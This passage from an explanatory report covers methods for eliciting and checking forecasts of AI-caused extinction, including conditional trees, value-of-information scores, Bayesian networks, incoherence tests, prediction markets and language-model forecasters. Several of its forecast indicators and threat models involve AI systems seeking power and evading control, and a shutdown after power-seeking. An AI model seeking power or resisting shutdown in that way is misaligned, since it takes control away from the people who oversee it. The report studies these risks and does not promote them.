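The product was closer to the truth for the two rarer combinations and further from it for the common one. A second experiment with 45 other students gave the same pattern. In the last row, the students put the condition at 86% when it was 90%, and the conditional probability at 82% when it was 89%, and multiplying compounded the errors. This is a small-scale example of the reluctance to give high probabilities that worries Yudkowsky. These results are for coloured shapes and a single multiplication, so they are weak evidence about a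 six-step forecast for 2070.

In the third experiment, which was closer to forecasting, Zhao and colleagues asked 557 people online about twelve pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each person saw only one question from each pair. The average probability was 46% for the event used as the condition, 45% for the other event given the condition, and 43% for both. Multiplying the first two gives 21%, about half the 43% that people gave when asked directly.

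Nobody knows the true probabilities here, but the direct answers look too high. People gave an average of 42% to the condition happening without the other event. Adding the 43% for both gives 85% for a condition they rated at 46% when asked about it alone. The unpacking effect probably explains much of the excess. If so, a product below the direct answer may be correcting an overestimate, and the gap doesn't prove a multiple-stage fallacy. The gap between the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% could likewise come from either an overestimate in the direct answer or a multiple-stage fallacy.

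### Asking for a chain

A questionnaire should state the whole condition at each step, because "if the earlier premises are true" makes it too easy to answer as if the question were about today's world. For Carlsmith's step 5, respondents could read that companies have built APS systems, that safe ones proved much harder to build than unsafe ones that were attractive to deploy, that somebody deployed the unsafe ones anyway, and that these have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Before giving a number, they could write down what else they would expect to be true of such a world, such as how governments had responded to earlier accidents. The condition should also include the deadline. If APS systems first become feasible in 2068, the remaining steps have only two years to happen, so each step can be much less likely to happen by 2070 than to happen eventually.

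The survey should also ask directly for the probability of the final outcome, once by the listed steps and once by any route. A random half of the sample should answer these questions before seeing the chain, because people who have just given six numbers may multiply them, as most of Carlsmith's reviewers seem to have done. Showing the running product after each step also helps. Someone with no view on whether step 4 deserves 65% may still have a view on whether there is a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070.

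When the product of a forecaster's steps doesn't match their overall estimate, the researcher should **ask the forecaster to resolve the mismatch**, because an analyst can't tell its cause from the numbers alone. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%. He could attribute the other 21 points to routes outside the six premises. If he thinks there are none, either some of his step probabilities are too low or 65% is too high. Because he put only 77% on APS systems being feasible by 2070, keeping both that figure and the 65% would require the other five steps to multiply to 84% instead of 57%.

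## Conditional trees

A conditional tree consists of indicators, which are events that could happen well before the final outcome. Each indicator has a yes branch and a no branch, and each branch has its own probability of the final outcome. The outcome can still happen if an indicator doesn't, whereas the catastrophe described by a chain such as Carlsmith's can't happen if any step fails.

Suppose the six-case forecaster, who puts extinction (E) at 3%, considers whether a leading company will have to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2030. The forecaster gives this a 30% chance, and puts extinction at 6% if it happens and about 1.7% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability,

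P(E) = 30% × 6% + 70% × 1.7% = 1.8% + 1.2% = 3%

The overall forecast must therefore lie between the forecasts on the two branches. If the forecast would rise when the indicator happens, it must fall, at least slightly, when the indicator doesn't happen.

### The 2024 study

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used such trees in *Conditional Trees* to look for informative questions about AI risk. Their final question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined by the 2022 tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors.

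The researchers first held hour-long interviews with 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would raise it a lot, usually one by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, so none could multiply the risk by more than ten. Beyond that, the yes branch alone would contribute more than the total probability of extinction. The interviewers noticed that people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events.

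A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each. They also made slower forecasts, with about 20 minutes suggested for each, on 13 of these questions and on ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. All eight had been skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and their average probability of extinction was 0.25%. Eleven concerned experts, whose average was 16.8%, each rated three or six questions, so only four to six experts rated any one question.

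### Value of information

An indicator is informative if learning whether it happened would change the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(new, old) = new × log₂(new / old) + (1 − new) × log₂((1 − new) / (1 − old))

The value of information is the average change over the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is:

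Value = P(yes) × KL(P(E given yes), P(E)) + P(no) × KL(P(E given no), P(E))

The highest possible value comes from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. For someone who gives extinction a 3% probability, this is 0.194 bits. The study expresses values as percentages of this maximum to compare people who start from different probabilities.

Suppose the six-case forecaster considers a second indicator, an AI system deliberately killing a million people by 2030. The forecaster gives this a 0.1% chance, but it would raise their probability of extinction to 50%. The change in the yes branch is large, at 1.55 bits, but multiplying it by 0.1% leaves only 0.0016 bits, and the no branch adds almost nothing.

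| Indicator | Chance | E if yes | E if no | Value in bits | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately kills a million people | 0.1% | 50% | 2.95% | 0.0016 | 0.8% |
| Company shuts down a power-seeking system | 30% | 6% | 1.7% | 0.0086 | 4.4% |

The shutdown only doubles the risk, but it is over five times as informative because it is much more likely to happen.

An unlikely indicator can still score well, however. One superforecaster in the study gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave a 0.5% chance to an indicator that would raise the probability of extinction to 10%. The indicator's value is only 0.0029 bits, but the maximum for someone at 0.1% is just 0.0114 bits, so it scored 25%. The score is this high because half of the forecaster's probability of extinction (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) lay in the scenario where the indicator happened.

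*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) instead defines this quantity as the expected fall in uncertainty. The two definitions agree when averaged over both branches but can differ on a single branch. For example, someone who moves from 0.1% to 10% has learned something important but is less certain than before.

### The most informative indicators

The table shows the study's five best indicators according to the superforecasters, the two that experts rated highest, and the best of the popular questions. AGI is "aligned" here if tests and expert surveys suggest that it does what people intend.

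| Indicator | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
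| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Popular question: OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The popular questions are a weak baseline, since people forecast them for many reasons other than their bearing on extinction.

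One superforecaster gave the 25% score to the indicator about voting, movement and money, and that score accounts for most of the indicator's 3.55% average. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the 2030 questions would still be about six times as informative as the popular ones. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person had given the indicator 1.8% and scored the pathogen question highest, at 43%. The pathogen question's score later fell to 1.2%, although its wording had also changed. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's quick and slow scores was 0.03.

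The comparison covers 13 of the 75 questions. Most of the 13 were shortlisted because superforecasters, or staff and collaborators standing in for the experts, had rated them highly, so the comparison is weak evidence about a typical question from the interviews. But the stand-ins predicted the experts' views poorly. For example, a question about AI systems buying goods by themselves, chosen at random from the low-scoring ones, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

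Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about alignment. The experts found later indicators much more informative (5.9% on average) than those for 2030 (0.63%). If there were no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would raise their forecasts by half on average, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AGI as a sign that no AGI existed at all. With so few respondents, no difference between two individual questions was significant, and the contrast between the groups could be noise.

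A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked why a warning shot (an early, alarming AI incident) would make experts more worried, since it might also push governments to act. Institute staff replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that an incident that shut people out of voting or banking might not provoke a strong response. In the adversarial collaboration, a series of incidents that killed many people would have lowered the concerned group's forecast.

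### Checking the two branches

The survey asked for three numbers: the overall probability of extinction, the probability of the indicator, and the probability of extinction if the indicator happened. The no branch follows from these:

P(E given no) = (P(E) − P(yes) × P(E given yes)) / P(no)

If the six-case forecaster had said 12% for the yes branch instead of 6%, that branch would contribute 30% × 12% = 3.6%. This is more than the total of 3%, so the no branch's contribution would have to be negative. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this mistake at first. The survey prompted forecasters once to revise an answer if the yes branch exceeded the total, and the team later contacted people whose answers were still incoherent. The team excluded three incoherent answers from one interviewee when calculating how far the interview indicators moved forecasts.

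This check catches only negative probabilities in the "no" branch, where the indicator doesn't happen. An expert who gave 17% to extinction, 90% to an indicator and 5% to extinction given the indicator would pass, because 90% × 5% is 4.5%, which is less than 17%. But the other 12.5 percentage points would have to fit within the 10% chance that the indicator doesn't happen, which implies a 125% probability of extinction in that branch.

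Calculating the no branch also hides inconsistencies in a person's views. If asked for that probability directly, the six-case forecaster might have said 2.5% instead of 1.7%, which would have made the weighted average 3.55%. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who starts at 10%, considers both branches and finds that they imply 13%. She keeps the original 10% in her formula and treats the mismatch as information, reasoning that an indicator that changed someone's mind must be informative.

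That reasoning confuses thinking about an indicator with learning whether it happened. Suppose someone's forecast is 13% whether or not the indicator happens, but their overall forecast is still 10%. The indicator makes no difference to the risk, yet the formula gives it 1.4% of the maximum, five times the score of the best popular question in the study. It would be better to show the person the implied 13% and let them revise any of the four numbers before calculating the value. The overall forecast should then stay the same for every indicator. According to the data notes in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, participants in the adversarial collaboration sometimes gave different overall probabilities for different indicators.

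### Why the expert tree doesn't match its scores

McCaslin and colleagues also published a diagram of the experts' views on three indicators. For each indicator, they averaged the factor by which it changed an expert's forecast, then multiplied the whole group's mean of 17% by that average. For the indicator about voting, movement and money, the average factor was 1.9, which gives 32% in the yes branch. Averaging the raw probabilities would have mixed people with very different starting points, because different experts had rated each indicator.

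These figures can't reproduce the reported information values. The experts gave this indicator an average chance of 37%. If the forecast rises from 17% to 32% when the indicator occurs, the indicator is worth at least 5.6% of the maximum, whatever happens in the no branch, but the reported score is 1.26%. The team calculated a score for each expert and then averaged the scores. One expert gave the indicator only a 5% chance but would have tripled their forecast if it occurred. In the diagram, that large update helps to raise the average forecast in a branch whose 37% chance comes mostly from other experts' estimates.

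Such averages can break the coherence condition even when every individual obeys it. The superforecasters gave the same indicator an average chance of 16% and an average factor of 13.4. Multiplying their mean forecast of 0.25% by that factor gives 3.4% in the yes branch. That branch alone would contribute 16% × 3.4% = 0.54%, more than twice the mean forecast. Applying one factor to a whole group can also give some members impossible probabilities. The experts' average factor for high investment with little attention to safety was 4.2, which would raise any forecast above 24% past 100%.

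### Several indicators at once

A tree with several indicators needs a probability of extinction for every combination of answers. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about four indicators together: the million deaths; the restrictions on voting, movement and money; the power-seeking system; and the pathogens. The sixteen possible combinations of answers form a partition. Seven people gave the probability of each combination and of extinction given that combination. The form required the sixteen probabilities to total 100% and showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied.

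If all four indicators happened, extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as in the group's overall forecast, and if none did, 0.3 times as likely. That forecast had risen from 0.25% in the earlier survey to 0.94%. The team attributes the rise to two people who raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. But those changes can raise the seven-person average to at most about 0.8%. The rest of the rise probably comes from averaging the combinations' probabilities separately from the risks within them, the same problem as in the expert diagram.

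Each extra indicator doubles the number of combinations. The last column below assumes that the indicators are independent conditional on whether extinction happens.

| Indicators | Combinations | Probabilities needed for a full tree | Needed with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 9 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 16,383 | 27 |

The saving is huge, but the assumption is often wrong. For a rare outcome, it lets a forecaster multiply the factors for the indicators. The superforecasters' average factors for the four indicators multiply to about 1,400, which would turn 0.25% into an impossible 350%. Their direct answer was 10.7. Single extreme answers inflate two of the averages, but the indicators also overlap, so someone who already knows that AI has killed a million people learns less from hearing that an AI system sought power.

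A Bayesian network is a compromise between these extremes. It consists of a diagram with arrows between events and a table for each event, which lists the event's probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Suppose the pathogens and the restrictions have no incoming arrows, the restrictions point to the power-seeking system, that system and the pathogens point to the million deaths, and the deaths and the pathogens point to extinction. The tables then need 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12 probabilities instead of 31.

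A forecaster multiplies one entry from each table to get the probability of a complete scenario. Any entries between 0% and 100% produce a single probability distribution, so a network is always coherent, though it may imply probabilities that its author would reject. Missing arrows are also assumptions. This example has no arrow from the power-seeking system to extinction, so once the forecaster knows about the deaths and the pathogens, learning whether AI systems had sought power would not change the risk of extinction, which few people worried about AI would accept.

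### Networks in AI risk models

So far, the AI risk models that use Bayesian networks and report results concern narrower harms than extinction. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. The team first estimated the risk with little or no AI and represented it as a Bayesian network. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change the numbers in one of the nine models, and language models simulating experts made estimates at scale.

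In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. In the risk model that both experts and language models rated, the language models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. The language models' estimate of total risk was also lower, and their answers expressed less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

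Their method avoids the averaging problem in the expert diagram by drawing thousands of random values from each expert's estimates and calculating that expert's total risk before pooling the results.

Extending this approach to catastrophe would be harder. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, intend it to cover loss of control, but not diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, so gradual disempowerment would be difficult to model this way. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also worried that few people have expertise in both AI development and the areas where it could do harm. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes using language models as panellists, because human panels can't estimate hundreds of interdependent numbers in a risk model one at a time.

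### Letting language models choose the indicators

Interviewing 24 people and writing 75 questions took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. At a small event in 2023, Molly and a colleague asked participants to judge indicators without telling them the source. The indicators from a specially trained GPT-3.5 came out as more informative than those from people in the room.

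Dai and colleagues ran a larger test with 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Eight language models each proposed an indicator that should resolve within a 30-day window, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved when it did. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, and picking the largest price movement in hindsight would have scored 0.129. More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may do better.

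Small differences in wording greatly changed how indicators scored. For a question about whether stolen jewels would be returned to the Louvre, one model's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. Another model's indicator also required charges, which came four days later, when the price had already adjusted, and it scored 0.002 bits.

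Language models may also be poor judges of what their forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the questions on which their repeated forecasts would disagree. The lists overlapped with the actual disagreements less than randomly shuffled lists did. For one basketball game, a model expected its forecasts to disagree about free throws, but they disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing future events with facts about the past. Still, when a language model is used to build a tree, it is useful to run the forecast many times and see where the answers diverge, because the model's list of indicators may leave out the ones that matter most to its forecast.

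## Checking forecasts for incoherence

Researchers often discover inconsistent answers only after a survey has closed. When AI Impacts cleaned its data, for example, it discarded timeline answers in which the probability fell as the deadline moved later. A questionnaire can flag simple mistakes like this while people are entering their answers. Other conflicts involve several answers at once, and finding them requires testing the whole set.

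### Checks inside a questionnaire

For a partition, the form can show a running total, so that someone who has assigned 94% sees that 6% is left. The total should appear only for partitions, because with overlapping outcomes it would push people to reduce estimates that were fine.

For nested outcomes and successive deadlines, the form can compare each new answer with the earlier ones. If two answers conflict, the message should give both numbers and the reason they conflict, such as "You gave extinction 10% and a global catastrophe 8%, but every extinction counts as a catastrophe." It shouldn't mark either number as wrong, because the respondent may have been too high on extinction or too low on catastrophe.

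Order checks can miss the mistake of splitting 100% among cumulative deadlines, which a few dozen people made in the AI Impacts survey. For example, answers of 20%, 30% and 50% for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are in the right order, but they add to exactly 100%. The form could therefore prompt the person to confirm that they mean a 50% chance by 2100.

Repeating a question in different words helps to separate noise from a lasting conflict between answers. Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate the probability of a global catastrophe both directly and through its parts, in three different wordings. The gap is the direct answer minus the total that the parts imply. Ann's gaps are +4, −5 and +1 percentage points, and Ben's are +3, +4 and +3. The average size of the gap is 3.3 points for both, but Ann's gaps cancel out, so averaging her answers removes the conflict. Ben's direct answer is higher than the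 parts imply under every wording. The repeats should be far apart in the survey, since people who remember their first number will probably give it again.

When a check fails, the form can block the answer, warn the respondent or only record the conflict. Blocking produces coherent data but can hide mistakes, because someone whose probabilities total 94% instead of 100% can add six points to the nearest box without the researcher knowing they were filler. Recording alone shows how common incoherence is but leaves the conflicts unresolved. The best default is to save the original answers, warn once, and save the revised answers too, letting people keep a conflict if they explain why in a sentence. Blocking makes sense for entries that can't be probabilities at all, such as 150%.

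### Testing all the answers at once

A set of answers can pass every comparison between two answers and still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives these three, using the outcomes from the six-case forecast:

- Extinction (E): 5%
- Loss of control without a global catastrophe ("D alone"): 7%
- A catastrophe, a loss of control, or both ("C or D"): 9%

Any two of these answers could be true together. To test all three, a researcher lists the mutually exclusive cases, treats their probabilities as unknowns, and marks which cases each answer covers.

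| Case | Unknown | In E | In "D alone" | In "C or D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E with D | x₁ | Yes | | Yes |
| E without D | x₂ | Yes | | Yes |
| C with D, but not E | x₃ | | | Yes |
| C alone | x₄ | | | Yes |
| D alone | x₅ | | Yes | Yes |
| None | x₆ | | | |

The answers are coherent if some values of the unknowns satisfy all of these conditions:

- x₁ + x₂ = 5%
- x₅ = 7%
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 9%
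- All six add to 100%, and none is negative.

Subtracting 5% and 7% from 9% leaves x₃ + x₄ = −3%, which is impossible. With twenty answers, few people would spot such a conflict by hand. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities, can detect it automatically.

The same method can measure the size of the conflict. The researcher finds the smallest t for which moving each answer up or down by at most t makes the set coherent. Here t is one percentage point, which gives 4% for E, 6% for "D alone" and 10% for "C or D". Andrews and Sarkar prove that this distance equals the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. At the forecaster's prices, the bettor sells $100 tickets on E and "D alone" for $5 and $7, and buys one on "C or D" for $9. The $3 difference, which is 1% of the $300 in tickets, is guaranteed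 profit because the ticket on "C or D" covers any payout on the other two.

Rounding to whole percentages can by itself move a set of forecasts up to half a point from coherence, so smaller distances in whole-number answers may reflect only rounding. Adding questions never reduces the distance, so people who answered more of them can look less coherent. The distance also understates conflicts between tiny probabilities. Someone who gives 0.4% to extinction and 0.1% to catastrophe is only 0.15 points from coherence, although they rate extinction four times as likely as the broader category that includes it.

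The test can also include conditional answers. "Extinction has a 60% chance, given a catastrophe" becomes x₁ + x₂ = 60% × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The program can also calculate which answers to the next question would be consistent with the forecaster's earlier ones. If the forecaster had given 3%, 4% and 12% for the three outcomes above, C would have to be 8%, while D could be between 4% and 12%.

The number of cases is the main limit on checking for incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's daily return into four ranges, which gives four cases for one day and 256 for four days. The 24 overlapping risks in the 2025 Delphi study could combine in almost 17 million ways, so a researcher would have to test them in smaller groups, and every group could pass even if the full set of forecasts was incoherent.

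### Seven causes that add to more than 100%

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, different people answer each question, so the forecasts for two questions can conflict without anyone having made a mistake. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), users assume that a global catastrophe happens and estimate the probability that a particular cause is responsible. The table compares forecasts from an undated spreadsheet with figures from the separate question pages, and those figures date from different times.

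| Cause | Spreadsheet | Question pages |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% |
| Bioengineering | 27% | 23% |
| Other risks | 21% | 20.6% |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | 9% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2.5% |
| Total | 132% | 112% |

The spreadsheet's figures add to 105% even without bioengineering. This total is incoherent only if the causes are mutually exclusive. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a summary of forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, quotes the AI question as covering a catastrophe "resulting principally from" the deployment of AI systems, which suggests one main cause per catastrophe. But there could be more than one catastrophe. A comment under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the series' author, gives the example of a nuclear war in 2030 followed by a bioengineered catastrophe in 2060.

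The summary reports a median of 33% for a global catastrophe this century. If the seven causes were independent and together had that chance of producing at least one catastrophe, their conditional probabilities would add to about 117%. The total of 112% is therefore not evidence of a mistake, unless forecasters took the questions to be about the first catastrophe only. The total of 132% is harder to explain, but it could be coherent if one catastrophe made others more likely.

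The groups of forecasters also differed greatly in size. By June 2026, 468 people had forecast on Metaculus's AI question and 222 on its bioengineering question, but only 33 on the "other risks" question, which Tamay (2021) added three years after the original ones. Each cause also has its own yes-or-no question, so any pull towards 50% in the forecasts would raise their total.

The post contains a clearer error. Its September 2023 table gives a 3.39% chance of near-extinction from AI, and its probabilities of catastrophe from the various causes add up to 12.7%. The figures derived in the text below it are a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe and a 1.9% chance of near-extinction from any cause. Both are impossible given the table, because the Fréchet bounds cap the chance of at least one catastrophe at 12.7% and require the chance of near-extinction from any cause to be at least 3.39%.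 The author probably updated the table and left the old sentence in place, since the 2022 estimate for near-extinction from AI was 1.56%, which is below 1.9%.

### Conditional markets that barely agree

Manifold is a prediction market where users bet play money and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Its *Conditional on the following events* took indicators from the 2024 conditional-trees study and asked how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, both if each indicator happened and if it didn't.

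| Indicator | Extinction if yes | Extinction if no | Chance of the indicator if extinction is 13% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes "administrative disempowerment" by 2030 | 34% | 8% | 19% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| An AI system is shut down for seeking power by 2050 | 45% | 13% | 0% |

The overall probability has to lie between the two branches of every pair, and only 13% does. An overall probability of 13% would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down a power-seeking system. The prices are technically coherent, so they would pass the linear programming test. A better check is to calculate the implied probabilities and ask whether anyone believes them. The market apparently had only two traders, and raising the 13% for revenue to 15% would have allowed less extreme beliefs.

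In a fourth pair, 66% is conditional on an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response, and 4% on an AI catastrophe with a sufficient one. Neither condition covers a world without a catastrophe, so the overall probability could lie outside the range from 4% to 66%.

An unconditional version of the question on Metaculus, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), stood at 2% among 76 forecasters. This is below all of Manifold's conditional figures, but the two platforms have different users. Metaculus also has conditional pairs, and it scores only the branch whose condition comes true (Metaculus, 2023). Users will therefore rarely lose points for a careless forecast on an unlikely branch.

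### One pricing rule for every question

Separate markets can contradict one another even when the questions are simple. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found Manifold at 55% for an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and at 56% for one that kills at least 10,000. A trader could have bought "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 55 and "no" on 10,000 deaths for 44. Together, these bets cost 99 and always pay at least 100. But traders had little reason to tie up money for years to gain about 1%, and each market had fewer than 15 traders who might have noticed the mismatch.

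The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule removes such conflicts by putting the questions into one market. Software acts as the market maker and keeps a price for every case in a partition. The price of an outcome is the sum of the prices of its cases, so the prices always obey the probability rules. When a trader raises the price of an outcome, the software multiplies the prices of the cases inside it by one factor and the prices of the other cases by a smaller one, keeping the total at 100%.

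Suppose the market starts with the six-case forecast and a trader raises extinction from 3% to 6%. The two extinction cases double, and the other four shrink by about 3%.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (E) | 3% | 6% |
| Global catastrophe (C) | 8% | 10.8% |
| Loss of control (D) | 8% | 9.8% |
| C or D | 12% | 14.7% |

One trade has updated every related forecast. Paleka and colleagues explain that a trader who moves an event's probability from p to p′ earns w × (ln p′ − ln p) if the event happens, where w sets the size of the market maker's subsidy. Doubling the market's probability of extinction would earn the trader 0.69w if extinction happened and lose about 0.03w if it didn't.

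Computing the prices is difficult because the answers to fifty yes-or-no questions can combine in over a quadrillion ways. Shortcuts exist when the questions have a simple structure, but nobody knows a fast method that always works. Suppose every combination of answers starts at the same price and someone wants to bet on a complicated condition involving all fifty answers. The correct price is the share of combinations that meet the condition, so computing it exactly means counting them. Even finding out whether the price is above zero means solving the satisfiability problem, which is known in computer science to be hard. Operators can restrict the bets that people may place, or they can use approximate prices, which may let small inconsistencies back in.

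No pricing rule can make a bet on extinction pay out, so traders who care only about their winnings will ignore every future in which everyone dies. If the six-case forecaster traded this way, they would pay nothing for a ticket on extinction and would price catastrophe at 5/97, or about 5.2%, instead of 8%, because they would be counting only futures with survivors. These prices are coherent, since they are probabilities conditional on survival, but they contain no information about how likely extinction is.

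Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a Manifold market on AI wiping out humanity by 2030 that closes early and returns everyone's stakes, while traders keep any profit they made by selling before then. Traders are betting on how the price will move, so the price may not match anyone's probability of extinction. The market stood at 13% when a similar one without this payout rule stood at 5%. The rule may explain some of the gap, but Yudkowsky's followers may also have raised the price, since they are more likely to find his market and to share his pessimism.

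The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100* will resolve to the probability that experts in 2100 think was correct in 2023. Those experts will exist only if humanity has survived, and that survival could lead them to judge that the risk was low.

Metaculus users compete for points, and some have joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability. A commenter under the post on catastrophic risks estimated a chance of around 1 in 10,000 that a user will be alive in 2100, the site will still be running, and the user will still care about the points, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the incentive to understate extinction risk.

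### Language-model forecasters

Researchers can ask a language model hundreds of related questions in separate sessions, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's.

Later that year, Paleka and colleagues used such checks to build a test of forecasters. They took questions from forecasting platforms and generated others from news articles, then had a language model combine them into logically related sets, such as P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q". Most of the forecasters they tested answered 500 sets for each of the ten consistency conditions.

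To measure a violation, the team treats the answers as prices set by a logarithmic market maker and calculates the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If a model gives q to an event and r to its opposite, this profit is

−2 × ln(√(q(1 − r)) + √((1 − q)r))

Answers of 50% to a question and 60% to its negation score about 0.01, which the team uses as the threshold for failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where forecasts of extinction tend to be. A model that gives 3% to extinction and 99.9% to survival scores 0.020, while answers of 50% and 52.9% score only 0.0008, although both pairs total 102.9%.

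On platform questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite. It failed 27% of the checks that a part is no more likely than the whole. The first check is stricter because the two probabilities must add to exactly 100%, so any noise creates a violation, while a part's probability can be anywhere below the whole's. The lower failure rate therefore doesn't show that o1-mini understood nested events better.

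The next table shows how closely the size of the violations tracked forecasting error across models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, two links | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three links | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Bounds on "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional questions predicted accuracy best, perhaps because they are hard to pass without understanding how events relate. By contrast, a forecaster who says 50% to everything would pass the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The team tested few models, though, and warns that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

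When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did not reliably improve on the others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast and then ran the same ten checks. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% for the bounds on the probability of "P and Q", but the model got worse on the check that compares an event with its opposite.

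Later results depend heavily on whether models answer the questions together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on lists of possible outcomes, such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000, and most did very well.

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 questions about a stock, either separately or together. Its average distance from coherence was 0.21 percentage points when it answered them separately and almost zero when it answered them together. Irrelevant remarks, including a user's "gut" estimate of 70%, made its separate answers less coherent. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of them were identical every time. The distance was 0.7 to 0.8 points for questions about a single day's return two to ten years ahead, but those questions were also more complicated.

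A model that gives coherent probabilities in a single list may still give incoherent ones when people ask it one question at a time. Anyone using a model to forecast AI risk should check its separate answers for conflicts, then ask the questions together to get a more coherent set of probabilities.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used the law of total probability to check seven recent models for incoherence. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right. In separate sessions, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source is careful, the probability that the plant will close if that source is careful, and the probability that it will close if that source is careless. The last three estimates imply a value for the first.

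GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the implied figures by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had larger average gaps, which were equal. Potash repeated some problems in three wordings and found that most of GLM's inconsistency was noise, like Ann's, while Gemini's had a clear lasting component, like Ben's. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent.

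Every problem had a known correct answer, so Potash could test whether incoherent answers tend to be less accurate. For each model, direct answers with large gaps were two to five times as far from the truth, measured in log-odds, as those with small gaps. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because two conflicting figures can't both be right. But the gap doesn't show which figure is more accurate. Across all the problems, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

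## Correcting incoherent forecasts

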